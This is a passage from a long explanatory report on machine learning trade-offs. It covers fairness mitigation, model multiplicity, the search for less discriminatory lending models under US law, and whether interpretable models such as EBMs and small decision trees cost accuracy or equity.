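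Accuracy fell most clearly when developers added a penalty for group differences to the training objective. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports pronounced trade-offs for two such methods in tests on image models. Randomly altering the training images, a routine technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. A carefully tuned ordinary model often matched the specialised methods. Some of the accuracy losses and gains reported for fairness methods may therefore reflect how well the researchers tuned the model they started from.

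Results also differ between datasets. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight common engineering practices, such as balancing the data and filling in missing values. It found significant fairness gains on German credit records but none on US income data. The test was small, with one type of model and one dataset for each field. *A Comparative Benchmark of Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (Shahariar, 2025), a master's thesis, compared nine models on income and reoffending data. The most accurate models had the largest fairness gaps, but many of the differences in fairness were too small to be statistically reliable.

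An overall accuracy figure can hide who gains and who loses. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for making programmes fairer, using income, credit, reoffending, marketing and health data. In 256 comparisons on a single characteristic, such as sex or race, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and the advantaged group's fell significantly in 52%. One widely used method, which gives more weight to under-represented cases in training, raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate from 60.5% to 66.1% on average and lowered the advantaged group's from 70.4% to 64.6%. Total accuracy could stay almost the same after such a change, even though many individuals got a different result.

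Chen and colleagues then applied the most recent of the methods only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The overall selection rate rose by about one percentage point. A lender with money to spare could make the extra loans, but a programme with only 500 places could not take extra people without turning others away.

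### Levelling down

A developer can also close a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. The developer could equalise recall by lowering it to 80% in the first group, but the model would then miss ten more cancers in every hundred in that group.

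Developers can do this without intending to. If they set an optimiser to equalise recall with the smallest loss of accuracy, the solution will usually raise recall for the worse-served group and lower it for the other. Both changes count equally because the fairness measure records only the difference between the groups. In the earlier lending example, the way to reach equal opportunity with the smallest loss of accuracy consisted entirely of refusing good applicants in group A.

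Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments on images and text in which bias-reduction methods harmed the better-served group, and in some cases every group, without benefiting the worst-served. They did not find this pattern in their own data, where one group's loss usually came with the other's gain. The programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied could not harm one group without benefiting another, because a place withdrawn from one group always went to somebody in another. A medical test has no fixed number of correct diagnoses to share out, so making it less accurate for one group doesn't in itself make it more accurate for another. For such systems, developers need to report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

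### Why an equally accurate but fairer model often exists

Two models can be equally accurate and still make their mistakes on different people. Suppose two lending models each get 160 of 200 decisions right, and all of their mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. One wrongly refuses 10 people in group A and 30 in group B, while the other wrongly refuses 20 in each. Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate but different models *model multiplicity*, and the collection of good models the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

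Formally, let *H* be all the models a developer is willing to consider, *L*(*h*) the error of a model *h*, and *h*\* the model in *H* with the lowest error. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

*R*(ε) = {*h* in *H* : *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + ε}

How far the lender can narrow the gap depends on the tolerance. Among the five lending models compared earlier, the most accurate had 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap in true positive rates. It is the only model in the set if the tolerance is one point, but a tolerance of three points lets the lender choose a model with 77% accuracy and a 3-point gap. Sampling error is one reason to allow some tolerance. If the lender tested its models on 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so some of the apparent differences between models may be due to chance.

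Black, Raghavan and Barocas, in *Model Multiplicity* (2022), described this freedom as both an opportunity and a concern. A developer can choose among equally accurate models based on fairness or another quality, such as simplicity. But if one model refuses an applicant a loan, another equally accurate model might have approved it, which makes the refusal hard to justify.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort a firm can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it started with. The argument depends on the firm's original model being less accurate than the best possible one. A lender that already makes the best possible use of its information cannot improve its model's accuracy, so the theorems about cut-offs apply in full.

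### How far a search can go

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when differing base rates make a loss unavoidable. They scored a decision rule by its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects how much the firm minds a wrong approval. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same score exists exactly when the current rule scores no more than

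*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*BR*₁ − *BR*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and *BR*₁ and *BR*₂ are the base rates. In the first lending example, each group had 100 people and the base rates were 80% and 50%, so 130 people would repay and 70 would default. When λ is 1, the limit is 1 − (100/130) × 0.3, or about 0.77. The lender's true positive rate was 80% and its false positive rate was 30%, so its score was only 0.5.

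So this lender cannot claim that unequal base rates alone force it to approve the groups at different rates. It may still be unable to build the fairer model, because the proof allows a rule to depend on whether each applicant will repay, which no lender knows in advance. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to reach every point that is mathematically possible.

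They also considered the objection that searching for a less discriminatory rule takes too much computing. Even with complete information about the population, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. However, they found an efficient way to get as close as the firm likes to the least discriminatory rule. A firm can therefore reasonably make this objection only if the law requires the very best rule, rather than one that is nearly as good.

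In their experiment on US census income data, they trained up to 100 models on random samples of the training records and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate set of data. On fresh test data, the chosen model's gap shrank on average as they trained more models, and its usefulness to the firm did not fall.

A rule must be checked on fresh data, because anyone can devise one that looks perfect on records they have already seen. Suppose a rejected applicant sues, and the court has the lender's old training data and a list of its recent applicants. A rule that approves only those who repaid in the old data, and everyone on the recent list, has perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but no bank could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore conclude that courts can't rely on measured performance alone and must also judge whether an alternative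 can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, given its complexity.

Firms also need to know when they can stop searching for a less discriminatory model, since the next one they train might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a firm keep training models for as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth the cost of training another. A regulator could use this rule to check whether the firm had done enough, though someone still has to decide how much a given reduction is worth.

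### Must US firms look for such models?

The idea of a duty to search comes from the US law of disparate impact, which covers policies that look neutral but harm one group more than another. A plaintiff first shows the disparity, and the firm can reply that it needs the policy for business reasons. The plaintiff can still win by producing an alternative that serves the firm equally well with less disparity. Laufer and colleagues note that by 2024, federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives while developing their models.

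For lenders, federal policy has since reversed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published a new rule on April 22, 2026, that took effect on July 21. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the rule states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August.

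Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, says in its guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360 reported that it was the second suit against the rule, in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

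The CFPB rule does not change the separate employment and housing statutes, which also allow disparate-impact claims, and states can make their own rules, as New Jersey has done. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. A lender can search for fairer models without giving any applicant's race to the model, but it must compare the results by race when it chooses one. Lenders in the United States therefore face different expectations depending on the state and the type of loan, and the new federal rule does not stop them from searching voluntarily.

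### When the model predicts the wrong thing

In a well-known health-care case, developers reduced inequity mainly by changing what the model predicted. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. The score predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be.

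Cost was a poor stand-in because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model predicted cost about equally well for both races, so checking its predictions against recorded costs would not have exposed the problem. Yet at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally ill patients had been equally likely to be selected, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically enrolled, rather than 17.7%.

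They then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. They also worked with the score's manufacturer to test a target that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

The hospitals' cost records could be entirely correct and still be the wrong thing to predict, so this is not label bias. A search through equally accurate predictors of cost might have turned up one that selected more Black patients, but nothing in the search would have favoured the sickest patients. Laufer and colleagues take the target as given in their analysis, though they point out that a plaintiff could challenge it as well. Changing the target may well make a model worse at predicting cost, but that is not a real loss for a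 programme meant to help seriously ill people.

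## Must a system that people can understand be less accurate?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that people who want accurate predictions usually have to give up simple models. He reasoned that medical and financial data come from complicated processes, so a simple formula loses some of their information. Breiman had helped develop a method for growing decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. He graded trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction. He also created the random forest, which combines the answers of many trees and is much harder to follow.

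The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she urged developers to use interpretable models for such decisions instead of adding explanations to models that nobody can follow. She answered Breiman directly in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), arguing that very small models perform about as well as complicated ones on most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. Tabular data come in rows and columns, like a lender's records, and outcomes are noisy when they can differ between people with identical records.

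In principle, the best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model of any kind, because requiring interpretability, like requiring fairness, only removes options. In practice, however, a lender trains its model on a limited number of past borrowers, and a complex model can pick up accidental patterns in their records that do not recur among new applicants. Simple models are less prone to this overfitting, so they sometimes predict better.

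Rudin also thinks Breiman was comparing complex models with poor simple ones. A linear model must change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, although the real risk is more likely to fall and then level off. Breiman's tree-growing method, published in 1984, chose its questions by rules of thumb. Newer algorithms search for the best tree overall, using computing power that he lacked.

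### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, the collection of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error.

1. Take a large class of complex models that contains a smaller class of simple ones.
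2. Assume that every complex model has a simple model close to it, within a distance δ. Distance here measures how much two models' predictions differ.
3. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole "ball" of models, made up of one good model and everything within δ of it.
4. By the assumption in step 2, there is a simple model in that ball. Everything in the ball belongs to the Rashomon set, so the simple model is also good.

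If several balls fit into the set of good models without overlapping, each contains a different simple model. So the more good models there are, the more simple ones are guaranteed to be among them.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Rudin and colleagues defend it by pointing out that small trees can approximate larger ones, and that a boosted model, which sums the outputs of many trees, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be far too big to read, and whether a readable tree approximates it closely enough depends on the data. Even a simple model in the Rashomon set can be less accurate than the best model, by up to two percentage points if that is the set's tolerance.

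*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova and colleagues, gives noise as one reason there are often many good models. When outcomes are partly random, a model's performance on its training data is a poorer guide to its performance on new cases. Analysts who check for this see that their complex models are overfitting and switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

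The argument does not apply to tasks with little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model can keep improving until it gets almost every picture right. Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate image and language tasks for this reason. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, adds that complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complicated and enough well-spread data exist to learn it.

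Rudin and colleagues tested their claim on loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition in 2018. The organisers wanted explanations of black-box models because they thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Average accuracy over ten test samples ranged across seven types of model from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an interpretable additive model. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. Results for the same model typically varied by about two percentage points between samples, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

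The FICO data suit simple models, though. They cover people at high risk of default, and no model predicted much more than 70% of their outcomes correctly, so the data are weak evidence about problems where outcomes are easier to predict.

### How an additive model works

Many recent interpretable models are generalised additive models. They replace the straight lines of a linear model with curves, but still add up a separate contribution from each input. For a lender predicting the probability *p* that an applicant will repay, the formula is

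log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance and higher numbers mean a higher chance. On the right, β₀ is a starting score, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the applicant's details, and each *f* is a curve that the model learns for one of those details. For predicting a quantity such as a house price, the left-hand side can be the price itself.

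An invented applicant illustrates the calculation:

| Input | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | +0.8 |
| Years in current job | 5 | +0.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −1.1 |
| Debts as a share of income | 30% | +0.3 |
| **Total** | | **+0.4** |

A total of 0.4 converts to a repayment probability of 60%. If the curve for missed payments gives +0.5 to people who have missed none, having no missed payments would have raised her total to 2.0 and her probability to 88%. The lender can print every curve, and the applicant can check the sum. A points scorecard works the same way but gives points for broad ranges of values instead of following a curve.

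The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used additive model. It learns its curves from many small decision trees:

1. Give everyone the same starting score, based on the overall repayment rate.
2. Take one input, such as missed payments, and fit a small tree to the errors in the current predictions. The tree may use only that input.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's correction to the scores.
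4. Do the same for the next input, and keep going round all the inputs, often thousands of times.
5. Add together all the trees for each input. The total is that input's curve.

Suppose 65% of all borrowers repay, and half of all borrowers have never missed a payment. If 85% of that half repay and 45% of the others do, predicting 65% for everyone is 20 points too low for the first group and 20 points too high for the second. The first tree separates the two groups, but the algorithm makes only a small part of the correction before moving to the next input, such as debt. If it made the full correction at once, it might attribute to missed payments some differences that debt explains better, simply because it used missed payments first.

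A purely additive model cannot learn that a missed payment is a worse sign for someone with heavy debts, because each input contributes independently of the others. An EBM can capture such interactions by searching for important pairs of inputs and adding a term for each, such as *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), which people can read as a coloured grid. Each extra pair may improve accuracy, but it adds another chart for the reader to understand.

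### How interpretable models perform in benchmarks

Additive models have done well against older black-box models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They ran 68,500 models in all to search for the best settings of each kind. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data, though additive models could still perform worse on some datasets.

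Sofie Goethals and colleagues used a stricter standard of simplicity in a study of 90 datasets, which INSEAD Knowledge summarizes for general readers in *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* The study predates the newest models. They limited the interpretable models to seven elements, such as seven rules or seven end points on a decision tree, because people can hold only about that many items in mind. For each dataset, they compared the best of these models with the best black box.

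According to the summary, using a simple model required no sacrifice of accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. In the study itself, however, the best black box scored higher on 69% of them. The difference was small on most datasets, but the black box scored much higher on a few and the simple model scored much higher on a few others. Black boxes had the biggest advantage where no straight line could separate the two outcomes, and noise in the data reduced that advantage.

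The researchers also trained simple models to copy the best black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes. This made the simple models slightly more accurate on average, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise.

The two comparisons are compatible, because a model with seven rules is much more restricted than one with a curve for every input. How much accuracy a lender gives up therefore depends on how simple the model has to be. A model with 30 curves is simple enough for a regulator who has a week to examine it, but probably too complex for an applicant reading a refusal letter.

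The choice of interpretable model matters more for predicting a quantity than for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs ranked first on the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, and linear models were among the weakest. On the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs were slightly ahead, but most of the other methods performed about equally well. The study did not include black-box models, so it does not show how far interpretable models lag behind them.

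### Newer models have widened the gap

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark, does include both kinds. It uses 51 datasets selected from 1,053 in earlier research, excluding those with problems such as duplicated data or unrealistic tasks. It rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The rating of a random forest with standard settings is fixed at 1,000.

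Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the full standings at the end of October 2026. A selection appears below.

| Model | Can people follow it? | Yes-or-no and other categories (38 datasets) | Quantities (13 datasets) | All 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 1,027 | 397 | 949 |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,268 | 1,105 | 1,220 |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,340 | 1,422 | 1,336 |
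| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,920 | 2,395 | 1,957 |

XGBoost is a popular boosted-tree model. Its rating implies that it would beat the EBM on about 60% of datasets where the task is to sort cases into categories, as in lending. Where the task is to predict a quantity, the figure is about 86%, but the ratings there are much less certain because they are based on only 13 datasets.

Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often computer-generated ones. A lender would give it past applications and their outcomes, and it would predict the outcomes of new ones without further training. Judging by its overall rating, it would beat the EBM on nearly 99% of datasets.

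Elo ratings show how often one model beats another, but not by how much. The leaderboard therefore also lists the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best method on each dataset. This averages 21% for the tuned EBM, 18% for tuned XGBoost and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. For a yes-or-no outcome, error is the share of pairs, such as one borrower who repays and one who defaults, that a model ranks in the wrong order. If an EBM misranked 20% of pairs, a 21% reduction would lower that to about 16%.

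These results count against Rudin's statement in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems. Her argument about simple models still explains why EBMs come close to XGBoost on many tasks. But a lender that insists on an interpretable model now gives up more accuracy than it would have a few years ago, because the best black-box models have improved. Property tax offices may lose even more accuracy because they predict prices, and less accurate estimates can also make the tax less fair.

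The loss also depends on the measure of accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, to help tax assessors choose which quarter of the houses to inspect. The best black box classified 89% of all houses correctly and the best interpretable model 88%. Among the quarter with the highest scores, however, precision (the share that did sell for at least $645,000) was 85% for the black box and 78% for the interpretable model. In every 1,000 inspections, assessors using the interpretable model would visit about 70 more houses below that price. In a second task, predicting which Portuguese students would fail, the best model of each kind had a precision of 77%.

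Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024) trained a deep network to produce a separate linear model for each case. They reported accuracy comparable to that of strong black-box models on a benchmark of 35 datasets. An applicant scored by such a system could see the exact weights behind her score, but not why the network produced different weights for her neighbour, so the system as a whole remains a black box.

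### What simplicity costs in computing

Interpretable models can need more computing to train. Finding the best small decision tree means comparing a huge number of possible trees, whereas the older method builds a single tree by choosing one question at a time. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm for optimal small trees took roughly 100 times as long as the older method. Its trees had fewer branches but were, if anything, slightly less accurate. More flexible interpretable models, such as EBMs, also took 10 to 100 times as long as the quickest methods.

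For a typical lender, these ratios amount to short delays. Rudin and colleagues found the seven-leaf decision tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds and an additive model with 11 inputs in 3.15 seconds. They report that even listing all the good models of a simple type usually takes only minutes. The delay matters more for an organisation that retrains on very large datasets every day.

The most accurate black boxes need a lot of computing too. Cheng and colleagues used roughly 2,700 to 3,500 hours of graphics-processor time to train their foundation model, which ranked eleventh on TabArena. A lender could download such a model without training it, but Erickson and colleagues recommend a powerful graphics processor for running this type. They ran EBMs on standard processors (CPUs) alone. Computing needs alone are therefore seldom a good reason to reject an interpretable model.

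Staff time may be the larger expense. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models are not easier to design, and that users are rarely satisfied with the first one because they can see its flaws. Each correction takes more work. A black box may have as many flaws, but its developers are less likely to notice them.

### Do people understand interpretable models?

Researchers usually call a model interpretable because of its form, without checking whether anyone understands it. Bell and colleagues did check, using the house-price and student tasks. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and showed each of them one black box and one interpretable model. There were four versions in all:

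- a random forest with no explanation of individual predictions
- a random forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction
- a linear model with its formula
- a decision tree with its diagram

All participants also saw a list of the inputs that most influenced the model's outputs overall. They then had to predict the model's output for a student or house and name the model's most important input. They rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

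Neither black-box nor interpretable models had a statistically significant advantage on the two tasks. Each comparison had 160 observations for each kind of model, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on the difference, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either kind.

Some of the four versions did differ significantly. In the housing task, people were best at predicting the output of the black box with SHAP, and in the education task, the black box without it. They were worst at naming the most important input with a decision tree. Many chose the input at the top of the diagram or one at the end of a branch, although they had just seen a list showing that another mattered more. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

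Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded people. A user who sees only a short list of important inputs can make a reasonable guess about the output, but one who also sees a formula has to work out how to apply it. The type of detail mattered too. The linear formula helped people name the most important input but didn't help them predict the output in an individual case. A lender might therefore help an applicant more by showing her the calculation for her own application than by sending her the whole formula.

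The experiment has weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. Participants spent about ten minutes on it and had nothing at stake. The question about the most important input confused some of them, because they saw one student or house but had to answer for the model as a whole. The experiment did not include additive models, whose charts may be easier or harder to read than a tree.

Understanding a model is also useful for more than predicting its output. An auditor or a refused applicant often needs to find a mistake in it, which the tasks did not ask anyone to do. A person may correctly guess that a black box will refuse an applicant without knowing that it relies on a faulty record.

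Rudin describes a case in which experts did find mistakes. Starting in 2007, her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods were no more accurate than logistic regression, a simple linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Because the power company's engineers could follow the simple model, they could point out problems in the data and help the team define the task better. Rudin says their comments made the predictions more accurate overall. This is one researcher's account of one project, but it describes a benefit that benchmarks don't measure, because they test every model on the same fixed data.

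## Does simplifying a model harm disadvantaged groups?

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that, under certain conditions, any simple rule for selecting people can be replaced by a more complicated one that picks better candidates and also admits more people from a disadvantaged group. Organisations that accept a less accurate model because it is simple may therefore be wrong to hope that it will also be fairer.

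### Sorting applicants into cells

Suppose a college has 200 applicants and 50 places. Each applicant has a high or low test score and a strong or weak essay, which makes four types. Each type has a true quality, meaning whatever the college wants from its students, such as good college grades. Half the applicants belong to an advantaged group, A, and half to a disadvantaged group, D.

| Test score | Essay | Quality | Group A | Group D |
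|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 10 | 40 people | 10 people |
| High | Weak | 7 | 30 people | 20 people |
| Low | Strong | 5 | 20 people | 30 people |
| Low | Weak | 2 | 10 people | 40 people |

Applicants of the same type are equally good whichever group they come from. D's disadvantage is that fewer of its members belong to the better types. Kleinberg and Mullainathan express this as a *disadvantage condition*, which requires the better of any two types to have the higher ratio of A's members to D's. Here the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, then 0.67, then 0.25 as quality falls.

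A selection rule sorts applicants into cells and scores each cell by the average quality of the people in it. The college admits people from the highest-scoring cell first, and draws lots when it cannot take a whole cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if it defines every cell by fixing some characteristics and ignoring the rest, and at least one cell contains people of different quality. A rule that ignores essays is simple. So is a small decision tree, because each end point is a cell defined by a short list of conditions, such as "high test score, strong essay".

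Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by two numbers. *Efficiency* is the average quality of the people admitted, not how much computation the rule uses. *Equity* is D's share of the people admitted. Raising that share narrows the gap in selection rates until it matches D's share of the applicants, but they count any further rise as an improvement too.

### Four ways to fill the places

| Rule | Average quality | D's share of places |
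|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 8.5 | 30% |
| Admit D's ten best, then ignore essays | 8.67 | 37.8% |
| Ignore essays but use group membership | 8.71 | 0% |
| Rank everyone by true quality | 10 | 20% |

If the college ignores essays, it draws lots among the 100 applicants with high test scores. Fifty of them have quality 10 and fifty have quality 7, so the average is 8.5. Thirty of the 100 belong to D.

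The college can do better on both measures if it first admits the ten members of D who have high scores and strong essays, then draws lots for the other 40 places among the remaining 90 high scorers, whose average quality is 8.33. Overall average quality rises to 8.67, and D gets about 19 places instead of 15. The college would have to read the essays of D's 30 high scorers to find those ten.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem states that such an improvement always exists. For every simple rule, another rule does at least as well on efficiency and equity whatever fraction of applicants the college admits, and does strictly better on both for some fraction.

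The theorem does not imply that the most accurate rule is more equitable. Ranking everyone by true quality gives an average quality of 10 but reduces D's share to 20%, because 40 of the 50 best applicants belong to A. A college choosing only between that ranking and the simple rule must trade quality against equity.

The better rule may also have to use group membership, as it does in this example. With 100 places, the simple rule already admits the best 100 people, so a better rule would have to admit the same 100. With fewer places, the better rule could only change the order in which it admits those people. Putting applicants with strong essays first raises quality but lowers D's share, unless the rule uses group membership.

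If the college knows it will only ever have 50 places, it could also draw lots for 36 places among applicants with high scores and strong essays, and for 14 places among those with low scores and strong essays. That gives an average quality of 8.6 and a D share of 31.2% without using group membership, but the college would pass over applicants of quality 7 for applicants of quality 5.

### Why some cell can always be split

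Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the first theorem by finding a few people whom the college can move up or down the ranking. The proof has two main cases.

1. **Some cell contains both groups and people of different quality.** A simple cell that doesn't fix group membership contains the same types of people from A and from D. The best type in the cell is above the cell's average, and some of its members belong to D. The college puts a few of them in a new cell with a higher score. It then reaches them sooner, which raises both quality and D's share.
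2. **Every cell with people of different quality contains only one group.** This happens when a decision tree asks about group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that there must then be a type whose A members get a higher score than its D members, although they are equally good. If the type's true quality is at or above both scores, the college moves a few of the D members up. If it is at or below both, the college moves a few of the A members down. If it lies between them, the college puts a few people from each group in a new cell between the two old ones.

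The second case depends on the disadvantage condition, which ensures that in any collection of two or more types, A's members are better on average than D's. For instance, A's high scorers average 8.71 and D's average 8.0. The proof also assumes that no two cells happen to have the same average, which a tiny adjustment to the numbers can ensure.

The new rule constructed in the proof moves only as many people as possible without disturbing the rest of the ranking, so the guaranteed gain may be very small. The rule may also randomly treat identical applicants differently.

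### How ignoring information makes group membership useful

By the second theorem, if a rule ignores group membership and puts people of different quality in the same cell, adding group membership makes it more efficient and less equitable.

If the college in the example read every essay, it would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Without the essays, group membership helps predict what they would have shown. If the college splits the high scorers by group, it ranks the 70 from A above the 30 from D and gives all 50 places to A. The average quality of admitted students rises from 8.5 to 8.71, but even D's ten excellent applicants are rejected.

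Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after such laws took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

Group membership can even predict who is qualified better than any single fact that determines qualification. Suppose applicants qualify if they can pass at least two of three tests. Each member of A has a 90% chance of passing any one test, and each member of D has a 10% chance. A college with places for half the applicants can check only one fact about each person. If it admits those who pass one particular test, 91% of them will be qualified. If it admits everyone in A and nobody in D, 97% will be qualified.

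### How far the theorems reach

The law may forbid the better rule, because admitting D's ten best applicants first gives them priority based on their group. The rules that equalise selection rates with the least loss raise the same legal problem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that, instead of a race or a sex, D could be a poor region or a type of school, which colleges often take into account already.

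The disadvantage condition is also demanding, because it requires more than a lower average for D. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, average quality is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D. But D's average is higher both among people who have a certain valuable characteristic (0.825 against 0.72) and, slightly, among people who lack it (0.05 against 0.047). D's overall average is lower only because a smaller share of its members have the characteristic. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In this case, adding group membership to the simple rule improves both efficiency and equity, the opposite of what one would expect from the second theorem.

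A model can be easy to understand without being simple in this sense. A points scorecard that starts at 2 and adds 5 for a high test score and 3 for a strong essay reproduces the true quality of all four types in the example. Any applicant could check the sum, and the scorecard gives each type a different score. Real outcomes seldom fit a sum so neatly, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether a similar theorem holds for linear models. They do prove a more general version of the first theorem, for any rule that ignores group membership and gives people of different quality the same score, provided that the score is their true average. It therefore applies to a crude black box as well as a small tree. The problem they identified comes from grouping different people together, and using a simple model is one common way of doing that.

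Sushant Agarwal extended the analysis to yes-or-no predictions, according to *SoK*, a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023). Agarwal showed that for every rule that ignores group membership and lumps different people together, some more complex classifier is both more accurate and fairer by a statistical measure, and gave an efficient way to construct it.

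### What fair decision trees cost

The theorems do not say how much a real organisation would lose by using a simple model, which takes experiments to find out. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, measured accuracy, fairness and interpretability together. They searched for the best small tree that met a fairness requirement, as follows:

1. Limit the tree to one, two or three levels of yes-or-no questions.
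2. Choose a fairness measure and the largest gap on it, δ, to allow between any two groups.
3. Use an optimisation program to search all trees of that size for the one that classifies the most training cases correctly while keeping the gap within δ.
4. Repeat for values of δ from 1 to 55 percentage points, and test the resulting trees on the quarter of the data held back from training.

They used the Broward County reoffending records, US census income data and German credit records. Their fairness measures included demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. For comparison, they applied other fairness methods to six common kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks.

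They proposed comparing the interpretability of such different models by their *decision complexity*, the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction.

| Model | Reoffending | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with two levels of questions | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
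| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

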